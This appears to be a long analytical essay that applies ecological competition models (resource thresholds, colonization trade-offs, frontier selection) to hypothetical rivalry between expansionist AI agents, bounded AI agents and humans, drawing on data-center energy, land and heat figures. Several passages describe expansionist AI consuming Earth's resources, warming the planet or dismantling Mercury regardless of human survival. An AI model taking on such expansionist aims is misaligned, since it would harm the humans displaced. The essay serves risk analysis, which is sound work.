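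Winkler, Boets and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of the dilution rate on microbial competition*, studied two bacteria that live on nitrite in sewage works. *Nitrospira* grows by at most 0.67 per day but does well on very little nitrite, while *Nitrobacter* grows by about 1 per day but needs more. At a dilution rate of roughly 0.6, *Nitrospira* won. In simulations based on that experiment, *Nitrobacter* won only above 0.64. Because it needed so much more nitrite, there was only a very narrow range of rates at which it won and *Nitrospira* could still have survived alone. When Winkler and colleagues assumed the lowest nitrite requirement reported for *Nitrobacter* in the literature, the rate above which it won fell to about 0.3.

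According to the formula, the crossing point shouldn't depend on how much of the resource flows in. Miyazaki, Takeya and colleagues report in *Effects of Ammonium Concentration and Dilution on the Competition* that it did depend on this for two algae fed on ammonium. But their conclusion relies on one treatment, and the winner given for it in their text differs from the one in their results table, so it is weak evidence against the theory.

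A rule that retired every AI agent after two years might therefore unintentionally favor fast growers. It would apply equally to frugal agents, but in the example the fast growers would end up with the resource. A regulator who wanted frugal agents to win would have to shut down fast growers more often. If the frugal agent's loss rate is 0.5, the fast grower's must exceed about 0.77 for the frugal agent to win.

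Replacing AI systems more often increases their loss rate without shortening human lives. In the example, raising only the fast grower's loss rate from 0.1 to 0.5 raises its R* from 0.42 to 2.67, so it leaves more than six times as much of the resource unused. Humans could therefore benefit from rapid turnover among AI agents even as it wiped out the slower-growing agents with the most moderate goals.

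### Frugal, efficient and slow are different things

The example assumes a trade-off between frugality and speed. Ecologists call this the *gleaner–opportunist trade-off*, where a gleaner grows well on scarce resources and an opportunist grows fast on plentiful ones. Without the trade-off, the same agent would win at every loss rate. The fast grower would do so if its k fell from 8 to 3.3 or less.

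AI agents may not face this trade-off. In *The evolution of competitive ability for essential resources* (2020), Bernhardt, Kratina and colleagues kept a single-celled alga in chemostats for 285 days, with different resources in short supply. In all five populations that were short of phosphorus, the minimum phosphorus they needed fell by 43 to 85 percent. Among populations short of nitrogen, the minimum nitrogen they needed fell in two and rose in one. Populations that became better at using one resource did not become detectably worse at using another.

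They point out that an organism still some way from the best possible design can improve in several ways at once. This probably applies to AI as well, since a better chip can run faster and use less power. Trade-offs should become more important as engineers approach physical limits, but an expansionist might exclude its competitors long before that.

Efficiency is different again. A population's *yield* is the amount of growth it gets from each unit of resource, and its growth rate is its yield multiplied by how fast it takes the resource up. A wasteful population can therefore grow faster than an efficient one by consuming more quickly. Imagine a chemostat supplied with 10 units of a resource, a loss rate of 0.5 and two populations that both have a k of 1:

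| | Yield | Fastest uptake | μ | R* | Size when alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient population | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 | 18 |
| Wasteful population | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.33 | 9.7 |

The wasteful population has the lower R*, so it excludes the efficient one, even though the same supply supports only about half as many of its members. Using less does not protect the efficient population, because its competitor can take whatever it leaves.

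The more efficient competitor can also win. In the experiment by Winkler and colleagues, *Nitrospira* outcompeted *Nitrobacter*. When each grew alone, *Nitrospira* reached about 13 times as many cells per milliliter, partly because of its higher yield. But according to the theory, it won because it could grow on scarce nitrite. A high yield helps a population only if it speeds up growth when the resource is scarce.

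### Two resources

With two resources, both competitors may survive. Suppose that two kinds of AI agent each need electricity and cooling water, and that neither can replace one with the other. Agent A can maintain itself on 1 unit of electricity and 3 of water. Agent B needs 3 of electricity and 1 of water. Bernhardt and colleagues list three conditions for stable coexistence:

1. Each competitor must be limited by a different resource. Here water limits A and electricity limits B.
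2. Each must use relatively more of the resource that limits it. Say that A uses two units of water for each unit of electricity, and B does the reverse.
3. The environment must supply the resources in a ratio between the two patterns of use. A supply of 10 units of each meets this condition.

The two agents then bring both resources down to 3 units, where each agent can maintain itself but not grow. Each runs short of its own limiting resource before it can take too much of the resource that limits the other, so either agent can recover when it is rare.

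If the supply of electricity doubles to 20 units, the third condition fails. B can keep growing until it has used 17 units of electricity and 8.5 of water. That leaves 1.5 units of water, less than the 3 that A needs, so B excludes A. Making one resource abundant can therefore end coexistence without directly harming either agent. If the second condition fails instead, and each agent uses mostly the resource the other is short of, the population that is already established wins, which ecologists call a priority effect.

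A single resource can sometimes support two species if its level varies. Clark and colleagues note that fluctuations in a resource can act as separate limiting factors when species respond to them differently. The frugal agent in the first example does better when R is below 2 and the fast grower does better when R is above 2, so a supply that alternated between abundance and shortage might support both. Electricity from solar panels varies in roughly this way, though the comparison is an inference.

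But variation doesn't always help. In *Microbial communities display alternative stable states in a fluctuating environment*, *Pseudomonas veronii* beat a faster-growing relative at tenfold daily dilution but lost to it at 10,000-fold. When dilution fluctuated, the pair could end up in either of two stable states, depending on the starting mixture.

### Wanting little and living on little

The theory predicts that populations able to survive on little will outcompete others, but an agent with bounded goals does not necessarily need little to survive. An AI whose only goal is to keep one greenhouse at a steady temperature may run on old, inefficient chips and fail as soon as electricity becomes scarce, while an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible may run on the most energy-efficient hardware available. R* depends on what an agent needs to keep running and multiplying, and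 its goals affect R* only indirectly.

In Tilman's theory, the winning species draws the resource down until its competitors starve. An agent that stops consuming when satisfied also doesn't do this. In the first example, with a loss rate of 0.1, a supply of 10 units and a yield of 1, a frugal population that grew as far as the resource allowed would reach 9.8 members and leave 0.2 units unused, too little for the fast grower. If the frugal agents are instead satisfied once there are four of them, they leave 6 units unused, and the fast grower moves in. It multiplies until it has about 5.6 members and only 0.42 units remain.

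The four frugal agents remain because they need only 0.2. They have lost nothing they wanted, and the two populations coexist on a single resource. Satisfaction acts as a second limiting factor because it limits the frugal population before scarcity does. The next table shows what happens when other kinds of agent face the same fast grower.

| | Satisfied at four members | Never satisfied |
|---|---|---|
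| Can live on 0.2 units | Both populations persist | The fast grower disappears |
| Needs 1 unit | The agent disappears | The agent disappears |

An agent's survival depends on what it needs and on what its competitor wants. This fits the earlier finding that an agent's restraint protects its competitor. It also gives bounded agents a more hopeful condition for survival than the two-population equations did. A bounded agent can be safe without defeating an expansionist, as long as it can live on what the expansionist leaves.

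The frugal agents lose that protection if the expansionist becomes more economical or if turnover rises. At a loss rate of 0.5, the fast grower leaves 2.67 units while the frugal agents need 5, so it outcompetes them despite their modest goals.

*Evolution of prudent predation in complex food webs* suggests detecting restraint in animals by comparing how much of a resource is present with the minimum its consumers need. A large gap is a sign that something other than hunger is limiting them. The same comparison could be made for AI agents. In the example, satisfied agents leave 6 units of the resource, though they could survive on 0.2. But the gap could equally exist because the agents are still growing or because a regulator is holding them back.

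For an agent that buys electricity, scarcity means a high price, so the equivalent of a low R* is being able to break even when power is expensive. An agent that uses a lot of power but earns a great deal from it might therefore outlast one that uses little and earns almost nothing. No source used here makes this comparison.

### When the frugal do win

Frugal agents displace fast-growing ones if the frugal agents keep multiplying until the resource is scarce. Each agent might have small, easily satisfied goals, but companies could keep starting copies as long as each new one earns enough to pay for its electricity. The population would then behave like an expansionist agent even if none of its members is one. The market experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues favored AI agents with low running costs, but it did not test this case, because resources were scarce due to a fee for each word rather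 than consumption by other agents.

Frugal agents that spread this way could be worse for humans than fast growers. In the example, the frugal population leaves 0.2 units of the resource and the fast grower leaves 0.42. Anyone who needs 0.3 units could live alongside the fast grower but not the frugal agents.

Productive agents may not ease the shortage, even though they add to the supply. *How public can public goods be?* (Lerch, Smith and colleagues, 2022) presents a mathematical model of two strains of microbes. One strain made a nutrient, kept part of it and leaked the rest into the water, where the second strain could use it without making any. If producers gained more growth from the share they kept than they lost by making the nutrient, they excluded the second strain. They also multiplied so much that they left less of the nutrient in the water than the second strain would have left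 on its own. The paper compares this to the rebound effect in economics, in which more efficient use of a resource leads people to use more of it.

AI agents that built power stations and sold some of the output could have a similar effect. They would add to the total supply of electricity, but if their numbers grew with it, less might be left for other users than before. The model applies only where producers can multiply until the nutrient limits them again, so a firm limit on the number of agents would prevent this outcome.

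## How far do the two kinds of agent need the same resources?

The worked examples used an invented number for how much the expansionists hinder the bounded agents. The real figure depends on which resources both kinds of agent need and whether supply can keep up with demand. The table covers the main resources, with humans as the bounded agents. A bounded AI system would need almost everything an expansionist one does.

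| Resource | Rivalrous? | Can the supply grow? | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Yes | Yes, currently by 3 to 4 percent a year | AI systems for everything they do, humans for most of modern life |
| Chips and memory | Yes | Yes, fast, but new factories take years | AI systems, and humans for phones, cars and computers |
| Land | Yes | No | Humans for food and housing, AI systems mainly for power plants |
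| Fresh water | Yes, within a region | Slowly, through reuse and desalination | Humans for drinking and farming, data centers for some kinds of cooling |
| Raw materials | Yes | Slowly on Earth, enormously in space | Both |
| Sunlight | Yes | No, but nearly all of it misses Earth | Humans for food and warmth, AI systems for power |
| Heat disposal | Yes, on Earth | Hardly at all on Earth, easily in space | Both |
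| Human attention | Yes | Only with the human population | Humans, and AI systems that depend on customers or staff |
| Money | Yes | Yes, but it only buys shares of everything else | Both, as long as they trade |
| Information | No | Yes, at almost no cost | Both |

### Electricity

Data centers, which house the computers AI runs on, used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, or about 55 gigawatts on average. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a review by the International Energy Agency (IEA), gives that figure and projects 950 terawatt-hours for 2030, around 3 percent of world demand. Total supply is growing too. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) forecasts that world consumption will rise by 2,100 terawatt-hours between 2025 and 2027, more than four times the increase projected for data centers from 2025 to 2030.

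So there is room for both at the moment, but data centers are growing much faster than the grid. The IEA projects that their electricity use will rise by about 14 percent a year, compared with 3 to 4 percent for electricity as a whole. If both rates continued after 2030, which nobody forecasts, data centers' small share of the world's electricity would grow to half by the late 2050s.

Overlap is already much higher in some places, because a household can't draw on a power plant on another continent. The largest data centers used almost 2 percent of US electricity in 2024–2025 (CBS News, *Largest data centers in the U.S. use as much electricity*, 2026). In at least four states, they took 10 percent or more of the electricity sold (Aldern, *Data centers' electricity use is soaring*, 2026).

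### What data centers have done to power bills

Data centers show what happens when a fast-growing population of machines shares a grid with households, though they are an imperfect stand-in for expansionist agents because companies own them and much of their computing has nothing to do with AI. US household electricity prices have risen by 33 percent since 2019, according to the research firm Rhodium Group, but researchers disagree about whether data centers contributed to the increase.

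*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) estimates that data centers lowered the average household's rates by 6 percent between 2019 and 2024. Simply comparing states could mislead, because developers may choose places where they expect cheap power. The paper therefore bases its estimate on the length of highway planned for each state in 1947, which should affect where data centers go but not what electricity costs. The highway plan predicts data-center growth only weakly, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, in Virginia, where data centers use over 20 percent of the electricity, prices rose by close to the national average.

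Two other studies find small increases. An MIT paper attributes a 2.1 percent rise in household prices between 2010 and 2024 to data centers, according to a Washington Post article quoted in Slashdot's *Do Data Centers Have a Smaller Effect on Electricity Prices* (2026). Nordqvist's *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (2026) reports that researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania compared 42 utilities and attributed about 4 percent of the household price increase from 2020 to 2025, or 0.17 cents per kilowatt-hour, to new data centers. For industrial customers, the effect was 15 percent of the increase, or 0.54 cents. All these figures cover data centers in general, so AI's share must be smaller.

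A large new customer can make power cheaper for everyone else because much of an electricity bill pays for wires and power plants, whose costs stay the same however much electricity is used. When data centers buy more electricity, each household's share of those fixed costs falls. In the Lotka–Volterra equations, this would be a negative competition coefficient, meaning that one population helps the other. Watten and colleagues warn that the benefit could reverse if the industry cannot build new supply fast enough.

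That may already have happened in the region served by PJM, which operates the grid in Pennsylvania, Virginia, Ohio and other states. PJM pays power plants in advance to be available. According to its independent market monitor, data centers added $10.48 per megawatt-hour to wholesale prices through these payments in the first seven months of 2026 (Utility Dive, 2026). The wholesale price had risen by $36.96 in a year, to $116.53. Even if none of the $10.48 had been there a year earlier, it would account for only 28 percent of the rise, but that figure excludes any effect data centers had on the price of the electricity itself.

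Many of the data centers behind these payments do not exist yet. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026) reports an earlier finding by the same monitor that forecasts of future data centers raised the price in one auction by 61 percent, while existing and committed ones raised it by 4 percent. Expected competitors can thus raise prices in a market, whereas in the ecological equations only competitors that are already present have any effect.

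In a model of Texas, the effect of data centers on household electricity costs depends on what new supply companies can build. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, simulated the grid in 2030 with all 371 announced data centers running, a total of 38.9 gigawatts. With no new power plants or lines, unmet demand would equal about a tenth of the demand the grid met. If companies built new lines, and new gas plants at existing sites, household costs would rise by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour in the summer season, about ten times the Harvard and Pennsylvania estimate. If they could also build gas plants beside the data centers, the increase would be 0.92 cents.

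Location mattered even more. Without new infrastructure, adding 5 gigawatts of data centers at Houston left 34.5 gigawatt-hours of demand unmet over a season, while adding the same amount at Childress, a small town in north Texas, left more than 500 times as much. A single competition coefficient for "AI and humans" would leave out nearly all of this variation.

### Chips, land and water

The supply of AI hardware has grown much faster than the supply of electricity. The capacity of the most advanced AI data centers more than tripled in 18 months, according to the IEA, and the largest technology companies spent over $400 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025. But the industry is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and the IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

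The companies that make this memory also make memory for phones and laptops, so the shortage can reach people who never use AI. The memory market has no equivalent of PJM's market monitor, which divides a rise in electricity prices among its causes, so AI's share of a rise in memory prices is harder to establish. Humans can live with more expensive phones, but a bounded AI agent that could not afford memory would stop running.

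The supply of land is fixed. Investigate Midwest's *Data centers have moved into rural America. So have the concerns* (2026) reports that data-center construction in the United States is moving into rural areas. The campaign group Farm Action argues that farmland near large projects ends up priced at what a developer would pay, which is more than many farmers can afford.

Worldwide, powering data centers still takes very little land. A solar farm produces very roughly 10 watts per square meter on average, so solar farms supplying every data center in 2030 would cover about 11,000 square kilometers, equal to less than a tenth of 1 percent of the world's cropland. But if data centers' demand for electricity kept doubling every five years, the solar farms would cover all the land on Earth by about 2100.

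Consumer Reports notes that data centers also compete with residents for water. This overlap is easier to remove, because a data center can cool its machines with air or recirculated liquid, though this usually takes more electricity. The earlier example assumed that electricity and cooling water could not replace each other. Where electricity can replace water, a water shortage somewhat increases the demand for power, and water is no longer a separate limit on AI.

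### Attention and money

An hour spent with one AI companion is an hour not spent with another, or with a friend. AI systems compete for human attention because they depend on people to buy, run and maintain them. An expansionist that no longer depended on people would have no reason to compete for their attention, so this overlap could disappear. But that would not be good for humans, because in Lo and Zhao's model, AI's dependence on people keeps human numbers from falling to zero.

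Money links demand for the other resources. Data-center investment has outgrown what technology companies can fund on their own, according to the IEA, so they increasingly borrow from the same capital markets that finance houses and factories. Two agents can therefore compete even if they share no physical resource, provided that producers can switch between supplying one and the other.

### Waste heat

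Nearly all the energy a computer uses becomes heat, and Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. It intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, or 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, reflects roughly 30 percent of that, and absorbs the remaining 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts.

The amount of heat a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. If machines added 1 percent to the heat Earth absorbs, its temperature would therefore have to rise by about a quarter of 1 percent, or about 0.7°C, to restore the balance, before any further effects such as melting ice. The added heat would be 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts, some 60 times humanity's present energy use. Data centers would reach that level in about 75 years if they grew by 14 percent a year, or in about 25 years if they grew by 50 percent a year, as AI-focused data centers did in 2025.

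This limit applies to nuclear power, fossil fuels and energy beamed down from space. Solar farms mostly avoid it, because the sunlight they use would have warmed the ground anyway, but they need land.

Heat also limits the two sides differently. Humans and their crops need a narrow range of temperatures, while many chips run hotter than any climate on Earth. An expansionist AI indifferent to humans would have no reason to stop warming the planet when humans began to suffer.

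### Sunlight

A human body runs on about 100 watts, so all of humanity runs on about 800 gigawatts, according to *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization. That is about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. It is a bare minimum, which humans could approach only in artificial habitats with manufactured food. To live roughly as they do now, they need most of Earth's sunlight, about 200,000 times as much, because crops turn only a small part of the light they receive into food and sunlight also keeps the planet from freezing.

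Almost all the Sun's light misses Earth, and an expansionist could collect it with a *Dyson swarm*, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how a civilization with self-replicating machines might build one from the planet Mercury. The machines start with one square kilometer of solar panels, use the power to mine material and launch it into orbit, and turn it into collectors that power more mining. Each cycle takes five years. On these assumptions, Mercury would be gone in 31 years, with most of its mass removed in the last four. The finished collectors would have enough area to surround the Sun completely at Mercury's distance.

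*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, by thequantummilkman, is one criticism of the schedule, and heat does seem to be a serious obstacle. Lifting Mercury's material against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. If this took four years and waste heat on the surface equaled just a tenth of the lifting energy, the surface would have to reach about 4,000°C to radiate the heat away, which is hot enough to boil iron.

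But a swarm needs far less material than the whole planet. Armstrong and Sandberg budget enough mass for collectors half a millimeter thick, although they expect the real ones to be films about a thousandth of a millimeter thick on a light frame. The films would use only about a thousandth of Mercury's mass. By the same calculation, launching that much in four years would heat the surface to about 500°C, not far above its present daytime peak. So dismantling the whole planet in 31 years looks much too fast, but heat alone does not rule out completing a swarm within decades.

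A complete swarm would block Earth's sunlight unless its builders left a gap. Because Earth moves around the Sun, a permanent gap would have to be a band running all the way around the swarm. For the Sun's whole disk to stay visible from Earth, a band at Mercury's distance would have to be about 860,000 kilometers wide, and the swarm would lose about 0.7 percent of its output. The band has to be this wide because the Sun is more than 100 times as wide as Earth. If the Sun were a point of light, the band would need to be only as wide as Earth looks from the Sun, and the loss would be about 0.004 percent.

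More collectors farther out could catch most of the light that escaped through the band, since only 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output has to reach Earth. Sparing Earth's sunlight could therefore reduce the swarm's output by anywhere from less than a billionth to nearly 1 percent, depending on the design. An expansionist might not accept even the smallest loss.

A gap in the swarm might also leave Earth too hot. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the collectors turn a third of the light they catch into useful energy. If the other two thirds left the swarm as heat, evenly in all directions, Earth would receive some of that heat on top of its normal sunlight. Because the heat a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, Earth's surface would warm by roughly 40°C. The builders would have to leave the gap and also direct the heat away from Earth.

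An expansionist might want the Sun's mass as well as its light. *On Eating the Sun* argues that advanced AI would eventually turn at least half of that mass into computers, fuel and supporting machinery, probably within 10,000 years. A gap in a swarm would not help humans then, and they would survive only if somebody supplied them with energy from another source.

### How the overlap could change

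AI systems now depend on the same grid as humans, chips from the same factories and land on the same planet. The overlap is high, but data centers use less than 2 percent of the world's electricity, so the total pressure on bounded agents is low. The pressure would rise if expansionists multiplied while they still depended on Earth. At the growth rates above, that growth could continue for decades before heat or land stopped it, but humans would probably notice power and farmland becoming expensive long before then.

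If most further growth happened in space, expansionists would use little of Earth's electricity, land or water, and could radiate their heat elsewhere. But their numbers could also grow enormously. Under the survival condition given earlier, a move into space protects bounded agents only if it lowers the competition coefficient by more than it raises the expansionists' capacity.

Sunlight is the clearest example. The Sun emits about 2.2 billion times as much power as Earth intercepts. If a swarm of solar collectors is spread evenly around the Sun, each watt it collects reduces Earth's supply by an average of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts, so a complete swarm would take all of Earth's sunlight. For Earth to keep any, a complete swarm must take less than that from Earth per watt collected. A swarm with a suitable gap would take none of Earth's sunlight, however large it grew.

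Humans could therefore face two dangerous periods, one while expansionists are crowded onto Earth and another if they later surround the Sun. The early period is probably more dangerous because it requires only that current growth continue. The later one depends on construction that may never happen and that its builders could make safer for humans with little loss to themselves. Humans do have one advantage in the early period, because they still run the power plants and chip factories that any expansionist would depend on.

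Bounded AI agents would gain less from a move into space, because they would need chips and power wherever they went. They would gain most by staying on Earth while the expansionists left, if enough power and hardware remained there for them.

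## Will expansionists move to the frontier and leave the rest alone?

If most growth happens in space, bounded agents might keep Earth because the expansionists have gone elsewhere. Some plants coexist in roughly this way. Fast-spreading weeds reach bare ground first and slower plants later crowd them out, but by then the weeds have seeded the next clearing. Ecologists call this the *colonization–competition trade-off*, in which the better local competitor spreads more slowly and so leaves empty sites to the faster one.

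### Settlers and pioneers

Richard Levins and David Culver modeled the trade-off in 1971, and Alan Hastings (1980) and David Tilman (1994) developed it further. Imagine a landscape of many identical sites, each with room for one occupant. The better local competitor holds a fraction p₁ of the sites and the faster spreader holds a fraction p₂. Each has a colonization rate, c₁ or c₂, which is how often an occupied site sends out a colonist that reaches another site. Occupants die off at a loss rate m. With equal loss rates, the equations in Cummings, Dahlin and colleagues (2025), *Routing Functions for Parameter Space Decomposition to Describe Stability Landscapes*, become:

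dp₁/dt = c₁ × p₁ × (1 − p₁) − m × p₁

dp₂/dt = c₂ × p₂ × (1 − p₁ − p₂) − c₁ × p₁ × p₂ − m × p₂

The better competitor takes any site it reaches, whether or not the faster spreader already occupies it, so its equation does not contain p₂. The faster spreader can settle only empty sites, and it loses sites to the better competitor at a rate of c₁ × p₁ × p₂.

Setting the better competitor's rate of change to zero gives p₁ = 1 − m/c₁. If m is 0.1 and c₁ is 0.2, it holds half the sites. A few faster spreaders arriving in this landscape would then grow, per occupied site, at the rate:

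c₂ × m/c₁ − c₁

This is positive only if c₂ exceeds c₁²/m, which is 0.4 here. The weaker competitor must spread more than c₁/m times as fast as the stronger one, so being slightly faster is not enough. The faster the stronger one spreads, the higher this ratio.

| Stronger competitor's colonization rate | Share of sites it holds | Rate the weaker competitor must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 33% | 0.225 |
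| 0.2 | 50% | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 2.5 |
| 1 | 90% | 10 |

Applying the model to AI requires deciding which kind of agent is the better local competitor. In the hopeful case, it is the bounded agents. They then hold their half of the sites however fast the expansionists spread, and the condition on c₂ determines only whether the expansionists survive. Expansionists with a colonization rate of 0.5 would fill 80 percent of the sites alone, but they hold 10 percent beside the bounded agents.

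If expansionists are the better local competitors, bounded agents survive only by spreading to empty sites more than twice as fast as the expansionists spread. Agents that are content with what they have seem unlikely to do that. Even if their sites never failed by themselves, they would still have to spread faster than 0.2, the expansionists' own rate, according to the general condition that Cummings and colleagues give for unequal loss rates. If expansionists are better at both spreading and winning sites, the model predicts that they exclude the bounded agents.

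### When an occupant cannot be evicted

The model assumes that the slower species takes over any site it reaches, but a seed cannot displace a full-grown tree. Yu and Wilson, in *The competition-colonization trade-off is dead*, showed that if newcomers cannot displace adults, the trade-off alone does not produce coexistence. Aguirre, Capitán and Alonso (2026), in *Coexistence coalitions in propagule disperser quasi-communities*, add that only one species then persists, unless the rates balance exactly. They consider displacement plausible for sea squirts and some grasses, but negligible in tropical forests.

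When nobody can evict anybody, each population grows at a rate of c times the fraction of empty sites, minus m, so it can maintain itself only if at least m/c of the sites are empty. This is Tilman's R* rule again, with empty sites as the resource. The population that needs the fewest empty sites wins. In the example, the bounded agents need half the sites to be empty, but expansionists with c = 0.5 leave only a fifth empty. The bounded agents are never evicted, but when one of their sites fails, an expansionist is more likely to refill it, and a small bounded population shrinks by about 6 percent a year.

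The outcome changes if bounded agents rarely lose sites. If their loss rate is 0.02 instead of 0.1, they need only a tenth of the sites to be empty, which is less than the expansionists leave when unchecked. If their sites never fail, they cannot lose any. Human property law works somewhat like this, since a dead owner's land passes to an heir rather than to whoever gets there first (this comparison is an inference). So bounded agents can keep their home either by winning contested sites or by never leaving one vacant.

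Differences between sites can also help species coexist. Aguirre and colleagues describe an earlier model in which species coexist because each does best in a different kind of place, so there can be no more species than kinds of place. Earth and the asteroid belt are different kinds of place, but this protects humans only if they compete better on Earth than AI systems do, and AI systems already run well here.

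### Does the trade-off exist?

Laboratory evidence for the trade-off comes mostly from microbes. *Ecological succession and the competition-colonization trade-off in microbial communities* (Wetherington, Nagy and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with two species of bacteria in rows of 85 tiny chambers joined by corridors. *Escherichia coli* spread through the chambers first, and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* followed hours later and took over most of them. In well-mixed flasks, *P. aeruginosa* always won, even when *E. coli* started with ten times as many cells. In the chambers, *P. aeruginosa* reached about 80 percent of the total after 12 hours before falling to 65 percent.

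*E. coli* survived partly because of its speed and partly because it formed clumps that blocked some of the corridors and kept the stronger competitor out. The experiment ended after two days, so it can't show whether the two species would have coexisted for long.

*Active colonization dynamics and diversity patterns are influenced by dendritic network connectivity* reports a similar pattern among seven microscopic species that feed mainly on bacteria. Species like these had excluded one another in single containers, but all seven survived in networks of connected containers. The weak competitors spread much faster than the strong ones. Such a trade-off makes sense if movement takes energy away from growth, and *Spatial scales of competition and a growth–motility trade-off* notes that being able to swim can do this in bacteria.

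However, the rate at which a species spreads is not fixed. Jeganmohan, Tucker and Cadotte (2014), in *Colonization Rates in a Metacommunity Altered by Competition*, found that two of four microscopic species, including the slowest spreader, reached new patches sooner when a competitor was present. Slow agents might also spread faster when they face competitors, which would weaken the trade-off.

The wider evidence for this trade-off is less clear. *On Testing the Competition-Colonization Trade-Off in a Multispecies Assemblage* (Cadotte, Mai and colleagues, 2006) called the supporting data ambiguous, and a more recent paper, summarized in University of Toronto Mississauga's *Ilia Ferzoco publishes in Journal of Animal Ecology*, still calls the evidence mixed.

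One reason is that population counts, the easiest data to collect, cannot test the model. *Competition–colonization trade-off can explain any observed abundances and assumed competitive hierarchies* (Hastings, McCann and Gellner, 2025) proves that for any abundances and any ranking of competitors, some set of colonization rates makes the model fit. Suppose one population holds 50 percent of the sites and another holds 10 percent, with a loss rate of 0.1. If the larger population is the stronger competitor, colonization rates of 0.2 for the larger and 0.5 for the smaller produce these shares. If the smaller one is stronger, rates of 0.28 for the larger and 0.11 for the smaller produce the same shares. A census of AI agents would therefore not reveal which kind wins when they meet.

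The fossil record gives some support to the hopeful view. When species migrated to new continents, competition drove few native species extinct (Catford, Bode and Tilman, 2018, *Introduced species that overcome life history tradeoffs can cause native extinctions*). One explanation is that all species face the same trade-offs, so no newcomer is better at everything.

Catford and colleagues argue that people now help some species escape these trade-offs, by planting them repeatedly and leaving their diseases behind. In one of their simulations, which had 20 species, the tenth-best competitor received a steady supply of seeds from outside. Depending on the size of the supply, three, five or seven of the ten weaker competitors died out. The nine stronger ones were unaffected. The extinctions were gradual, so an early count would have missed most of them.

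AI agents may resemble a heavily planted crop, because companies that keep launching copies of a system add new ones from outside, however well the existing copies are spreading. Engineers can also improve a system's speed and competitive strength together. In the worked example, bounded agents with a colonization rate of 0.8 survive as fugitives on a quarter of the sites when the stronger expansionists have a rate of 0.2. If the expansionists raise their rate to 0.29, the bounded agents die out.

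### Selection at the front

A moving front also changes the population that spreads. People released cane toads in Queensland in 1935, and the toads have been spreading across northern Australia ever since. They advanced about 10 kilometers a year in the early decades and about 50 by the 2000s. Toads at the front have longer legs and travel farther than those in long-settled areas. In every generation, the fastest toads reach the front and breed with each other. This selects for speed even when speed is harmful in other ways, and some of the largest toads at the front develop spinal arthritis.

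In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson worked out what the same process would do to a civilization spreading between stars. He assumes that colonists send out "seeds", which travel to a distant star or other rich site, build a colony and launch more seeds. In his model, nobody can enforce property rights in empty sites, so each goes to whoever arrives first. Colonists differ in what they want, and the process runs long enough for selection to determine which colonists are at the front.

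Hanson concludes that colonists at the leading edge must move at the highest average speed they can sustain. In simplified form, they maximize

x / T, subject to N / A ≥ 1

where x is the distance between one colony and the next, T is the time from the founding of one to the founding of the next, N is the number of seeds a colony launches, and A is the number it must launch for one to survive the trip.

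Suppose a colony's resources grow tenfold every ten years. After 30 years, it launches 1,000 seeds at half the speed of light toward sites 10 light-years away. If one seed in 100 survives, the colony founds ten new ones. Each generation takes 50 years, so the lineage advances at a fifth of the speed of light. A lineage that launches after 20 years would have only 100 seeds and would found just one new colony per generation. But each generation would take 40 years, so it would advance at a quarter of the speed of light and pull ahead.

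Any lineage that multiplies at the front could trade some of that growth for speed in this way. The trade continues until the lineage has no growth left to give up, which means that on average exactly one seed from each leading-edge colony survives to found another. The colonies themselves grow enormously, but nearly all the seeds they launch die on the way.

In this model, few colonists stay far behind the front, and those who do are rushing to catch up. Hanson therefore thinks that long after a wave of colonization had passed, a region could contain lone inhabited systems like ours, surrounded by plentiful unused resources. This sounds quite good for bounded agents, since the front would leave so much behind.

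### Staying behind

Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a later book chapter, describes in more detail what the front would leave behind if every colonist cared only about the race. The front would consume the prime resources, as a wildfire burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning tree trunks. Most sites would contain only abandoned colonies and the wreckage of failed seeds.

But selection works only weakly against a lineage that devotes a tiny fraction of its resources to staying put, so it can remain competitive at the front for a long time. If a few colonists stayed at each site, or even at only a few sites, they would soon develop almost the whole region. Hanson also assumes that travel between stars takes so many resources that even a moderately developed site can repel invaders with fewer resources than the invasion would require. The first colonists to settle a site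 could then hold it indefinitely.

This is good news for bounded agents that already hold a site, but less so for those hoping to gain others. Descendants of the leading-edge colonists would hold most of the settled region, because those colonists arrived first and left some of their number behind. Selection hardly acts on what these descendants do once they stop expanding, so they could have almost any values, and some might be bounded. But a slow population that never joined the expansion would keep only its original site.

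Hanson gives at least a 5 percent chance that these assumptions will fit at least 5 percent of humanity's descendants in a million years. One important assumption is that colonists must make many stops. Armstrong and Sandberg propose launching probes directly from the Solar System to every reachable galaxy. If that is feasible, only one or two generations of colonies would separate the Solar System from most reachable sites, so there would be little opportunity for selection.

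### Can patient agents keep up?

Even in a long race, an agent that wants to build something can first send out the same probes as a locust (an expansionist that values only growth), at the same speed, and start building after the race is over. The AI researcher Paul Christiano's *strategy-stealing assumption* is the more general claim that agents with good values can copy any competitor's way of gaining resources, and so have no built-in disadvantage.

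Carrying different goals might barely slow a probe. A probe that can build a colony must already store a vast amount of information, and instructions about what to do later would add very little. If they slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, it would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year over a journey of 10 billion light-years, which is less than four days' travel at the speed of light. Error-correcting codes could also keep the original goals unchanged from copy to copy.

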